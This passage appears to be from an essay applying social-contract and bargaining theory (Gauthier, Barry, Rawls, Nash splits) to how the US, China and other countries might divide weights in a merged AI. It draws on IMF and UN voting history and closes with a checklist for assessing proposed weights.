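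An AI race is a mixture of the two. Some of the danger would exist even without the stronger side, because the weaker side's own system might go wrong. The rest comes from the stronger side's decision to race. In the earlier example with linear utility, 70/30 odds and a 20% risk of ruin, the weaker side expects 24 units from racing and gets 34 from the Nash solution. Suppose it would have had 50 if neither side had raced. The deal leaves it 10 units better off than racing but 16 worse off than mutual restraint. Whether its consent legitimates the deal depends on whether the stronger side was entitled to race, which the consent itself doesn't establish.

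The law invalidates some agreements made under pressure. Courts can release a party from a contract on grounds such as duress or gross unfairness, but *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* notes that they do so only in fairly extreme cases. Between states, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) voids a treaty that one side obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The conference that adopted it also condemned economic and political coercion, but only in a separate declaration. If a state signed a merger because its rival had threatened to bomb its data centres, the merger would probably be void, but it would probably stand if the state signed for fear of losing a technology race.

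Barry would have found this line too narrow. His *Theories of Justice* (1989) opens with a chapter on noxious neighbours, and Pelligra's *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail* applies that example to a worker who accepts overtime because refusing might mean losing the next contract, a tenant who rents a damp flat to avoid homelessness, and an indebted country that accepts a lender's harsh terms. No one uses force and both sides gain, but one side has a far worse alternative to the deal, and the other profits from this. Barry's test is whether people who met as moral equals could reasonably reject the principle behind the deal.

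Cancelling all such deals would often hurt the people they exploit. The tenant, for example, would lose the flat. It makes more sense to say that the tenant has good reason to sign but is still entitled to complain about the terms. The weaker party in an AI deal could be in the same position. Its consent would give it a reason to keep the deal, but would not show that its share was fair.

Consent also means little if people don't understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A few insiders became enormously wealthy. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* uses this as a warning about early deals. A government that traded away resources in space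 might know even less about their value than the Russians knew about their vouchers.

### Buchanan and Gauthier on where bargaining starts

Two theories of the social contract disagree about this starting point. The economist James Buchanan, in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), began with a world without law, in which people divide their effort between producing goods, taking other people's and guarding their own. Eventually nobody can gain by changing how they divide their effort, and Buchanan called the result the natural distribution. Everyone can then gain from an agreement to disarm, because they can spend the effort that went into fighting and guarding on producing goods. But nobody will accept less than they already have, so people who do better in the conflict also do better under the contract. Buchanan accepted that where some people were much stronger, the contract might resemble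 slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for slightly more than subsistence.

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), also derived morality from a bargain between self-interested people. But he didn't let a party bargain with anything it had obtained by making another party worse off than if the two had never interacted. Gauthier adapted this condition from John Locke, who thought people could claim land if they left enough for others.

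Buchanan and Gauthier would treat stolen technology differently. Suppose two laboratories could produce 100 units together or 40 each alone. Laboratory A then steals B's models, which raises A's fallback to 50 and lowers B's to 30. If utility is linear and the laboratories can pay each other, bargaining from Buchanan's starting point gives A 60 units and B 40. Gauthier would cancel the effects of the theft, so each would get 50. The remedy for extortion in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* would not help B, because A already has the models and would want to use them if talks failed.

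Gauthier's condition restricts the race itself much less. When only one party can have a prize, each would be better off if the other didn't exist. In the example with 70/30 odds and a 20% risk of ruin, the stronger party expects 56 units from racing, but with no rival it could have taken its time and had all 100. Racing doesn't make it better off than it would be without its rival, so Gauthier's condition permits it to race. His bargaining rule, which for two parties is the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, then gives it 66 units, as Nash's does. Gauthier's theory therefore excludes theft and sabotage but lets a party keep most of the advantage from an ordinary lead.

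Gauthier's main reason for the condition was practical. In one of his examples, slave owners find whips and overseers expensive, so they free their slaves in return for a promise to keep working. Once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise. But this reasoning assumes that the agreement depends on voluntary compliance. If a merged AI could enforce any terms forever, the stronger side would have nothing to fear from unfair ones, and Gauthier's argument would lose its force when the weaker side most needed it.

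### Barry's critique of mutual advantage

Barry called theories like these "justice as mutual advantage" and thought they failed for a reason that Gauthier's example also shows. Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, explains Barry's argument that a theory of justice should explain both which rules are just and why people would keep them, and that the two explanations should fit together. In these theories, people make the agreement out of self-interest, but self-interest also gives them a reason to cheat whenever they can do so unnoticed.

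Gauthier replied that people do best when others trust them, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Another critic, Jonathan Wolff, pointed out that cheating threatens an agreement only if enough people do it, and whether enough do is a question of fact. Cross thinks it is strange to decide what is just on this basis. In his reading, Barry's deeper complaint is that justice should restrain self-interest, whereas these theories only organise it more efficiently.

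A tamper-proof merged AI would stop the parties from cheating, but it wouldn't address the deeper complaint that the deal itself can still be unjust. Barry's alternative was to start from people's moral equality and look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Anyone who proposes an unequal rule has to justify it to those who get least, and pointing out how well others do is not enough. An 88.5/11.5 split based only on the odds of winning would be very unlikely to pass this test.

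It is harder to say which split would pass Barry's test. Richard Arneson, another critic Cross discusses, complained that the test amounts to telling people to follow the rules with the best moral reasons behind them. One delegation could reasonably argue for an equal share for each country, and another for shares proportional to population. Barry gives stronger grounds for rejecting a split that merely reflects power than for choosing its replacement.

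### Whether contribution is a better ground

Contribution has a recognised place in theories of justice, but the odds of winning do not. In a 1958 paper, Rawls counted reward for services to the common good as one of the three ideas that make up justice, with liberty and equality. A 70% chance of successfully robbing a bank gives nobody a claim to 70% of the money. Hobbes thought the winner of a race merits the prize, but only because somebody has offered it, and nobody was in a position to offer control of the world's future to whichever developer won the AI race.

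Still, Rawls's principle favors contributors less than a proportional rule does. It allows an inequality only if everyone in the arrangement can expect to be better off with it than without it. Suppose the United States would contribute 80% of a project's chips in return for any share of at least 55%. Raising its share from 50% to 55% brings in the chips, which may leave China better off too. Raising it from 55% to 80% brings in nothing more and reduces China's share by 25 percentage points, so the principle does not support that part of the increase.

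A party's claim also depends on how it acquired what it contributes. Otsuka cites another passage in which Rawls considers a society where luck has made property very unequal, and distinguishes reciprocity from mere gains over people's present situation. The American lead in compute reflects private investment and engineering skill, but also export controls that limit what China can buy. By Gauthier's standard, refusing to sell China American designs doesn't worsen its position, because without the United States the designs wouldn't exist. The standard is harder to apply to American pressure on the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, since the machines are Dutch but contain American components. China's compute includes smuggled chips, which are a poor basis for claiming to deserve a share. Both countries' models also learned from text and code written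 by millions of people around the world, who get no credit when negotiators count only chips and capital.

People who invest voluntarily have a good claim to a return, but that is different from a claim to decide what an AI does to everyone else. Shareholders in a power company receive dividends but don't choose which households get electricity. Contribution is therefore a better basis for dividing a joint project's profits than for setting the weights in an AI whose decisions also affect people who own none of it.

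### Parties with nothing to bargain with

A party that can't win the race, add anything useful to a joint project or damage anyone else's prospects gets nothing under any of the power-based measures. Gauthier accepted a similar conclusion about morality in general. He based morality on mutual benefit, so he placed animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities outside it.

Most countries are close to this position in an AI race. In his plan for an international AGI project, published by Forethought, MacAskill admits that the small group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the equity. MacAskill says he isn't happy about this, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control of AGI, since otherwise one country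 would make all the decisions.

The plan does give outside countries that agree not to train frontier models cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and some of the equity. Forethought presents these benefits mainly as a way to discourage theft, espionage and racing, and adds that they are fairer. A country that could never have trained a frontier model would receive them too, although it would give up nothing by promising not to train one. To that extent, the plan gives weak countries more than their bargaining power would get them.

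MacAskill's defence is a good reason to prefer his plan to American control, but it doesn't make the plan just, and he doesn't claim that it does. It also matters who uses the defence. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not return unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. A friend of the family could honestly give the same advice, but it is outrageous coming from the kidnapper, because he is the one who won't return the child without payment. An outside adviser can similarly tell other countries that the United States won't accept less than a majority, but American negotiators who said so would be citing their own refusal as though they had no control over it.

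Future people can't bargain at all, and most of those who live under a permanent deal will be born after it. Rousseau argued that even if people could give away their own freedom, they couldn't give away their children's, so a government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it. Permanent weights would fail this test even if the original parties had split them evenly. MacAskill's plan does better because its members would have to renegotiate the terms by 2045, though only people alive at the time could negotiate.

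Hobbes thought it impossible to make a covenant with animals because they don't understand speech and can't accept or transfer a right. In a merged AI, animals' interests would count only as far as some party cared about them. Even a party with a small weight could sometimes protect them, since a weighted sum reflects how much each decision matters to each party. If that party cared only slightly, or was willing to trade the protection for something else, the animals would be unprotected.

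### A partial veil of ignorance

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues, more hopefully, that uncertainty about the race could make early deals fairer. It draws on the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Harsanyi argued that people behind the veil who maximise expected utility would choose the rules that maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off. Two states that don't know which of them will win the race also have reason to choose terms they could accept if they lost. Threat points will matter more once they know which of them will win.

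By the paper's own account, this is only a partial veil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls's full veil hides people's personal characteristics, values, and social and historical circumstances. The United States and China know all of these about themselves. They don't know who will win, but may have a good idea who is more likely to.

The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much this matters. It shows the guaranteed number of units, out of 10,000, that someone with logarithmic utility would value as much as each deal if they had an equal chance of ending up on either side of the Forethought race.

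| Odds of winning | Split under the Nash solution | Value to someone equally likely to be on either side |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 5,000 |
| 70/30 | 69/31 | 4,631 |
| 90/10 | 88.5/11.5 | 3,194 |
| 99/1 | 98.5/1.5 | 1,227 |

The race is worth only 100 units to this person, whatever the odds. By this standard, even a very lopsided deal is far better than none. Compared with an even split, a deal made at 70/30 loses little, but one made at 99/1 loses about three quarters. Uneven odds look worse sooner under Rawls's concern for the worst-off, because at 70/30 the weaker side's share has already dropped from 5,000 units to about 3,115.

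The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Locke's social contract to show what can happen when people agree without a veil of ignorance. In Locke's version, everyone starts with equal political rights but knows their own sex, race, wealth and abilities. Locke assumed that women, as well as men with little property, could rationally give up their political rights in return for the benefits of government. Everyone is better off than they would be with no government, but a small class of propertied men ends up with all the votes.

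The partial veil also covers only the parties to the deal. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's population, so someone who could turn out to be anyone on Earth would have roughly a four in five chance of belonging to neither. An even split between the two could look very unfair to that person.

An old objection to the veil of ignorance is that hypothetical agreements don't bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Rawls never meant the veil to create obligations, only to help people work out what their own convictions about justice imply. China can therefore use the thought experiment to argue that an even split is fairer, but it can't oblige the United States to accept one.

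### A truce or a shared standard

In his 1958 paper, Rawls contrasted his theory with an older view, going back to the Greek Sophists, that justice is a pact between people of roughly equal power who would dominate each other if they could. Such a pact is stable only while the balance of power lasts. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he called such an arrangement a modus vivendi. His model was a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Each keeps the treaty because breaking it would not be in its interest, and each would pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other on these terms where neither side could win.

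Rawls contrasted a modus vivendi with stability "for the right reasons", in which people keep the terms because they think them fair, and would keep them even if they became stronger. Suppose the United States and China agree on an even split. If either would leave as soon as its odds of winning passed 92%, their agreement is a modus vivendi, even though the split is equal. Floating weights would be a modus vivendi too, because they would write the balance of power into the agreement.

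A merged AI with complete control could keep the terms in place after the balance of power changed, even if no one thought them fair. Rawls did not count such stability by force as the right kind. Whether the parties thought the terms fair would matter most during the handover, when one could still back out and that belief might be all that stopped it. Afterwards, people who thought their share unjust would have a lasting motive to look for flaws in the system.

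Rawls thought that people could come to value a modus vivendi for its own sake. Religious toleration began as a reluctant truce, and over several generations many people came to value it in this way. They could argue about its terms and change them as their views changed. People living under permanent weights could come to think an old bargain unfair, but they would have no way to revise it.

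## Limiting the part that power plays

Negotiators who think that power gives nobody a right to a share must still account for it, because a party that expects more from racing than from a deal will race. But power determines only the smallest share each party will accept. To draft a rule that starts from power and then departs from it, negotiators would estimate these minimums, subtract them from the total, and decide who receives the rest.

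### Measuring the room

In the Forethought race at odds of 90/10, the leader accepts any share above about 40%, and its rival accepts almost anything. That leaves about 60% of the resources to allocate on grounds other than power. A deal could give the leader 45%, its rival 25% and countries outside the race 30%, and both racers would still prefer it to racing.

Each percentage point added to the leader's chance of winning the race makes the minimum weight it will accept about a tenth larger. A leader that signed for 45% at 90/10 would therefore want to leave once its chance passed 91.3%, so negotiators who want the deal to last would offer it more than 45%. At 99/1 the leader would reject that deal, because it demands about 91%, which leaves less than 9% to bargain over.

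If the racers' utilities are linear, the share that can be reserved for outsiders shrinks to what the racers would expect to lose from the shared risk of the race. If the joint project avoids a 20% risk of ruin, it can reserve up to 20 of 100 units for outsiders, whatever each racer's odds of winning. Without such a risk, reserving any amount for outsiders would make at least one racer prefer to race.

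When utilities are logarithmic, a shared risk of ruin also lowers the smallest share the leader would accept. With a 15% risk of ruin, counted as no worse than losing, a leader with 99/1 odds would accept about 23% instead of 91%. Persuading the leader that the race is dangerous could therefore help everyone else more than persuading it that its share is unfair.

### Who pays for the outsiders' share

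The racers may not want to use the room this way, since every unit they give to outsiders comes from their own surplus. The burden can also fall mostly on the weaker racer. Suppose the two reserve 30% for outsiders and divide the rest by the Nash solution:

| Deal at odds of 90/10 | Leader | Rival | Outsiders | Leader leaves if its odds pass | Rival leaves if the leader's odds fall below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
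| Nash solution, nothing reserved | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 98.7% | 23% |
| 30% reserved, Nash solution for the rest | 64.3% | 5.7% | 30% | 95.2% | 31% |
| 30% reserved, 25% guaranteed to the rival | 45% | 25% | 30% | 91.3% | 15% |

The reserve cuts the leader's share by about a quarter and the weaker rival's by half. The leader then gains much less from a deal, so it has less to lose if the talks fail and can hold out for more of what remains. The rival has good reason to oppose the reserve unless the agreement also guarantees the rival a minimum.

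The agreement should also settle whose share falls if the leader's odds rise. At 95/5, the leader needs a 63% share, 18 points more than it gets in the last row. Outsiders would probably lose all 18 points and keep only 12%, because they can't threaten to race. A clause that cut the rival's and outsiders' shares in proportion would leave the rival with about 17% and outsiders with about 20%.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests another use for the surplus, which is to fund moral public goods. These are projects that people value for moral reasons, no matter who pays for them. The racers might give up units more willingly for these projects, because each would value everything the fund achieved, not only what its own contribution achieved.

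### Minimums and reserved shares

A guaranteed minimum can lose its value if the agreement states it as a fixed number. The IMF's founders gave every member 250 "basic votes" on top of the votes that came with its quota. That number stayed the same as quotas grew, so basic votes fell from 11% to 2% of the total, according to the IMF (2008). A reform agreed that year tripled the basic votes and protected their share, which the IMF now fixes at 5.502% of all votes.

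Even a well-protected minimum may be too small to change any decision. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, reports that Ethiopia has 4,459 votes. About 3,007 of these come from its quota and the rest, roughly a third, are basic votes, but the total is still only 0.09% of the voting power. In a merged AI, a minimum weight might secure nothing at all if utilities are linear, so the minimum should guarantee an outcome, such as a quantity of resources.

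Reserved shares for outsiders are also weak because the parties who give up those shares usually write the conditions. In MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, the members decide which countries are in good standing, so they could take back part of the 10% reserved for such countries by disqualifying some of them. The draft treaty published by Forethought also promises these countries a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" but gives no figure. If those resources turn out to be worth far more than the project's profits, that promise will matter much more than the 10% share.

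Outsiders would disagree among themselves about how to divide a reserve. MacAskill's rule would divide half of it equally among countries and half by population. If a 30% reserve were divided this way among the 191 UN members other than the United States and China, a country with 1% of those members' people would get about 0.23% of all resources. Populous countries would object to the equal half, and small countries to the half divided by population. Governments would receive the shares, so little might reach their citizens.

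### Caps and compression

A cap on the leader's share works only if it is above the leader's minimum. In the Forethought race, a cap of 60% would work until the leader's odds of winning passed 94%. The leader would object that it gets nothing for contributing beyond the cap, and it might keep its remaining chips out of the project.

Capping votes also doesn't limit other kinds of influence. The United States has only about 16% of the IMF's votes, but GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* describes how the IMF scaled back its work on climate and gender under American pressure, and gave its second-highest post to the US Treasury secretary's former chief of staff. Members reportedly felt pressure to avoid discussing climate. A cap is failing if the capped party keeps getting its way on matters where it lacks the votes.

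Compression is a gentler method. The IMF's quota formula raises each member's calculated share to the power of 0.95, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. That exponent would change a 90/10 split only to 89/11, but an exponent of 0.5 would change it to 75/25. Unlike a cap, compression always gives the leader a larger share for contributing more. It can still reduce the leader's share too much. At 99/1, an exponent of 0.5 would give the leader 90.9%, just under its minimum of 91.2%.

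### Blended formulas

A blended formula gives power only part of the say. If population counts for a fraction b, each party's share is

(1 − b) × its share of power + b × its share of population

The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning and b were one half, it would get 47% of the weight, China 13.5% and everyone else 39.5%. In the Forethought race, the United States would still sign for any b up to about 0.58. If its chance of winning were 99%, that limit would fall to 0.08. Blending also weakens the incentive to build up power before signing, since extra power adds less weight.

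The parties would then argue over the formula. In the one the IMF adopted in 2008, the size of a member's economy counts for 50%, its openness to trade and finance for 30%, the variability of its foreign receipts and capital flows for 15%, and its reserves for 5%. Size is a weighted average of output at market exchange rates (60%) and output adjusted for differences in prices (40%). Developing countries had long wanted the adjusted figure, which makes their economies look larger.

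*IMF Voting Reform* proposes a much larger departure, basing votes only on population, preferably on its square root. Under the square-root rule, a country with 100 times as many people as another would have ten times as many votes. As a fallback, the paper proposes raising the combined share of equal votes and population votes to 25% or 33% of the total. In the Forethought race at 90/10, a population component of 33% would leave the leader with about 62%, well above its minimum.

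Agreeing on a formula doesn't ensure that anyone will apply it. China holds around 6% of the World Bank, less than half what the bank's own formula suggests, according to The Business Times' *China's funding of development institutions up sharply*. American and other Western officials have slowed any change, arguing that members have not reached a consensus and that China lacks transparency. Mark Sobel, a former US Treasury official quoted in DT Next's *The IMF files*, explained that votes have to add up to 100%, so one country can rise only if another falls, and "nobody's willing to pay for that increase". A widening gap between members' formula shares and their actual shares shows that the old balance of power still decides the outcome.

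### Vetoes on the gravest decisions

The parties can leave the shares unchanged and limit what a large share allows its holder to do. They could require a supermajority, or the consent of every founder, before anyone changes the merged AI's values, releases a more capable version or uses force.

A veto preserves the default, which is whatever happens when the parties can't agree, so the choice of default matters as much as the voting threshold. A minority that blocks the release of a new model leaves things as they were, but one that blocks the shutdown of a malfunctioning model keeps it running. A sensible agreement would therefore make it hard to release a model and easy to pause one. The leader would object that a small bloc could then halt the project to extract concessions. One compromise is to let a minority order a pause that expires after, say, 30 days unless a majority renews it.

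The UN Security Council is an example of an institution whose vetoes cover too much. Sharei's *Reviving Article 109* reports that its permanent members cast eight vetoes in 2024, the most in any year since 1986. In 2025 the council adopted 44 resolutions, the fewest since 1991. Its five permanent members had over half of the world's people in 1945 and have 26% now. Governments have begun to propose alternatives, including China's Global Governance Initiative and a "Board of Peace" discussed in Washington. The drop in resolutions could have other causes, but together with the proposed alternatives it suggests that members no longer expect the council to decide anything important.

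### Timetables from power to equality

The parties could start with shares based on power and move to equal or population-based shares by an agreed date. Climate negotiators have a formula for this. In the early 1990s the Global Commons Institute proposed "contraction and convergence", under which each country's share of permitted emissions would begin at its current share and end at its share of the world's population. *Resource Sharing Models* sets out the calculation, which repeats every year:

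new share = (1 − C) × last year's share + C × population share

Here C is the fraction of the remaining distance that the country covers that year. If C is 1/4 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/2 in the third and 1 in the fourth, the country reaches its target in four equal steps.

Suppose the United States starts with 90% in the Forethought race and moves in equal steps over 20 years to 4%, its share of world population. It would fall below its minimum of 40% in the twelfth year. If it could still race at the same odds, it would leave the agreement by then, and probably earlier if it looked ahead. Making it impossible to leave would not help, because a patient government would foresee the final 4% and refuse to sign. The final weights, like the initial ones, therefore have to give each side at least its minimum. A less patient government might sign anyway and leave the loss to its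 successors, who would find the timetable harder to keep.

The UN Charter's founders promised the countries without vetoes that a review of the charter would come up within ten years. In 1955 the General Assembly voted to hold a review conference "at an appropriate time" and created a committee to choose the date. The Assembly renewed the committee six times by 1965 and in 1967 kept it going without setting another deadline, but the conference has never taken place.

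The IMF's timetable has weakened in a similar way. In 2008 its staff described the new agreement as "dynamic, not static", because shares would be realigned every five years. Proposals for realignment were due in June 2025, but they were postponed to the spring of 2026 and reduced to a set of principles, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025). The IMF (2026) published the principles in April. They call for gradual reform that protects the poorest members' shares and avoids excessive change in any single review, but they contain no new formula. Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026) points out that the United States had still not ratified even the 2023 quota increase that month, although the increase leaves every member's share unchanged.

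Intelsat's members completed the renegotiation they had promised, although the new terms took effect four years after the talks began. A likely reason they finished, according to Forethought's history, is that the interim agreements assigned specific duties. The governing committee had to report on the alternatives, and the United States had to convene the negotiations. At the final conference, a two-thirds majority could amend whatever remained in dispute. An AI agreement could go further and change shares automatically on the agreed date unless a supermajority voted to stop it. The party that stood to lose from the change would then no longer benefit from delay.

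The date also needs a clear trigger. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the parties have five years from the arrival of AGI to agree on permanent terms, and an expert committee decides, if necessary, when AGI has arrived. A party that did well under the interim terms would have reason to dispute the committee's finding, but the final deadline of 2045 would limit the delay.

Powerful states that oppose a change at first may later accept it. When the General Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Security Council, four of the five permanent members opposed the change or abstained. All five had ratified it within 20 months, under pressure from a UN membership that had more than doubled. But the enlargement left their vetoes intact, so their ratification is only weak evidence that they would give up power itself.

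### A checklist for proposed weights

- How does the proposal measure power? Recalculate the weights with another reasonable measure and see how far they move.
- On what date does it measure power? Check who was unusually strong then, and whether the parties knew the date early enough to prepare for it.
- What does it assume would happen without a deal? A continuing race, a pause and mutual sabotage lead to different weights. Exclude any threat that a party would not want to carry out if talks failed.
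- How much weight would one more data centre earn before signing, or before the next review? If the extra weight is worth more than the data centre costs, expect a build-up.
- Over what range of odds would every party stay? Calculate it with linear as well as logarithmic utility, and compare it with how far the odds could move before the handover is complete.
- Who was left out of the talks? Look for the exact amount they receive, and for anyone who could later take it away.
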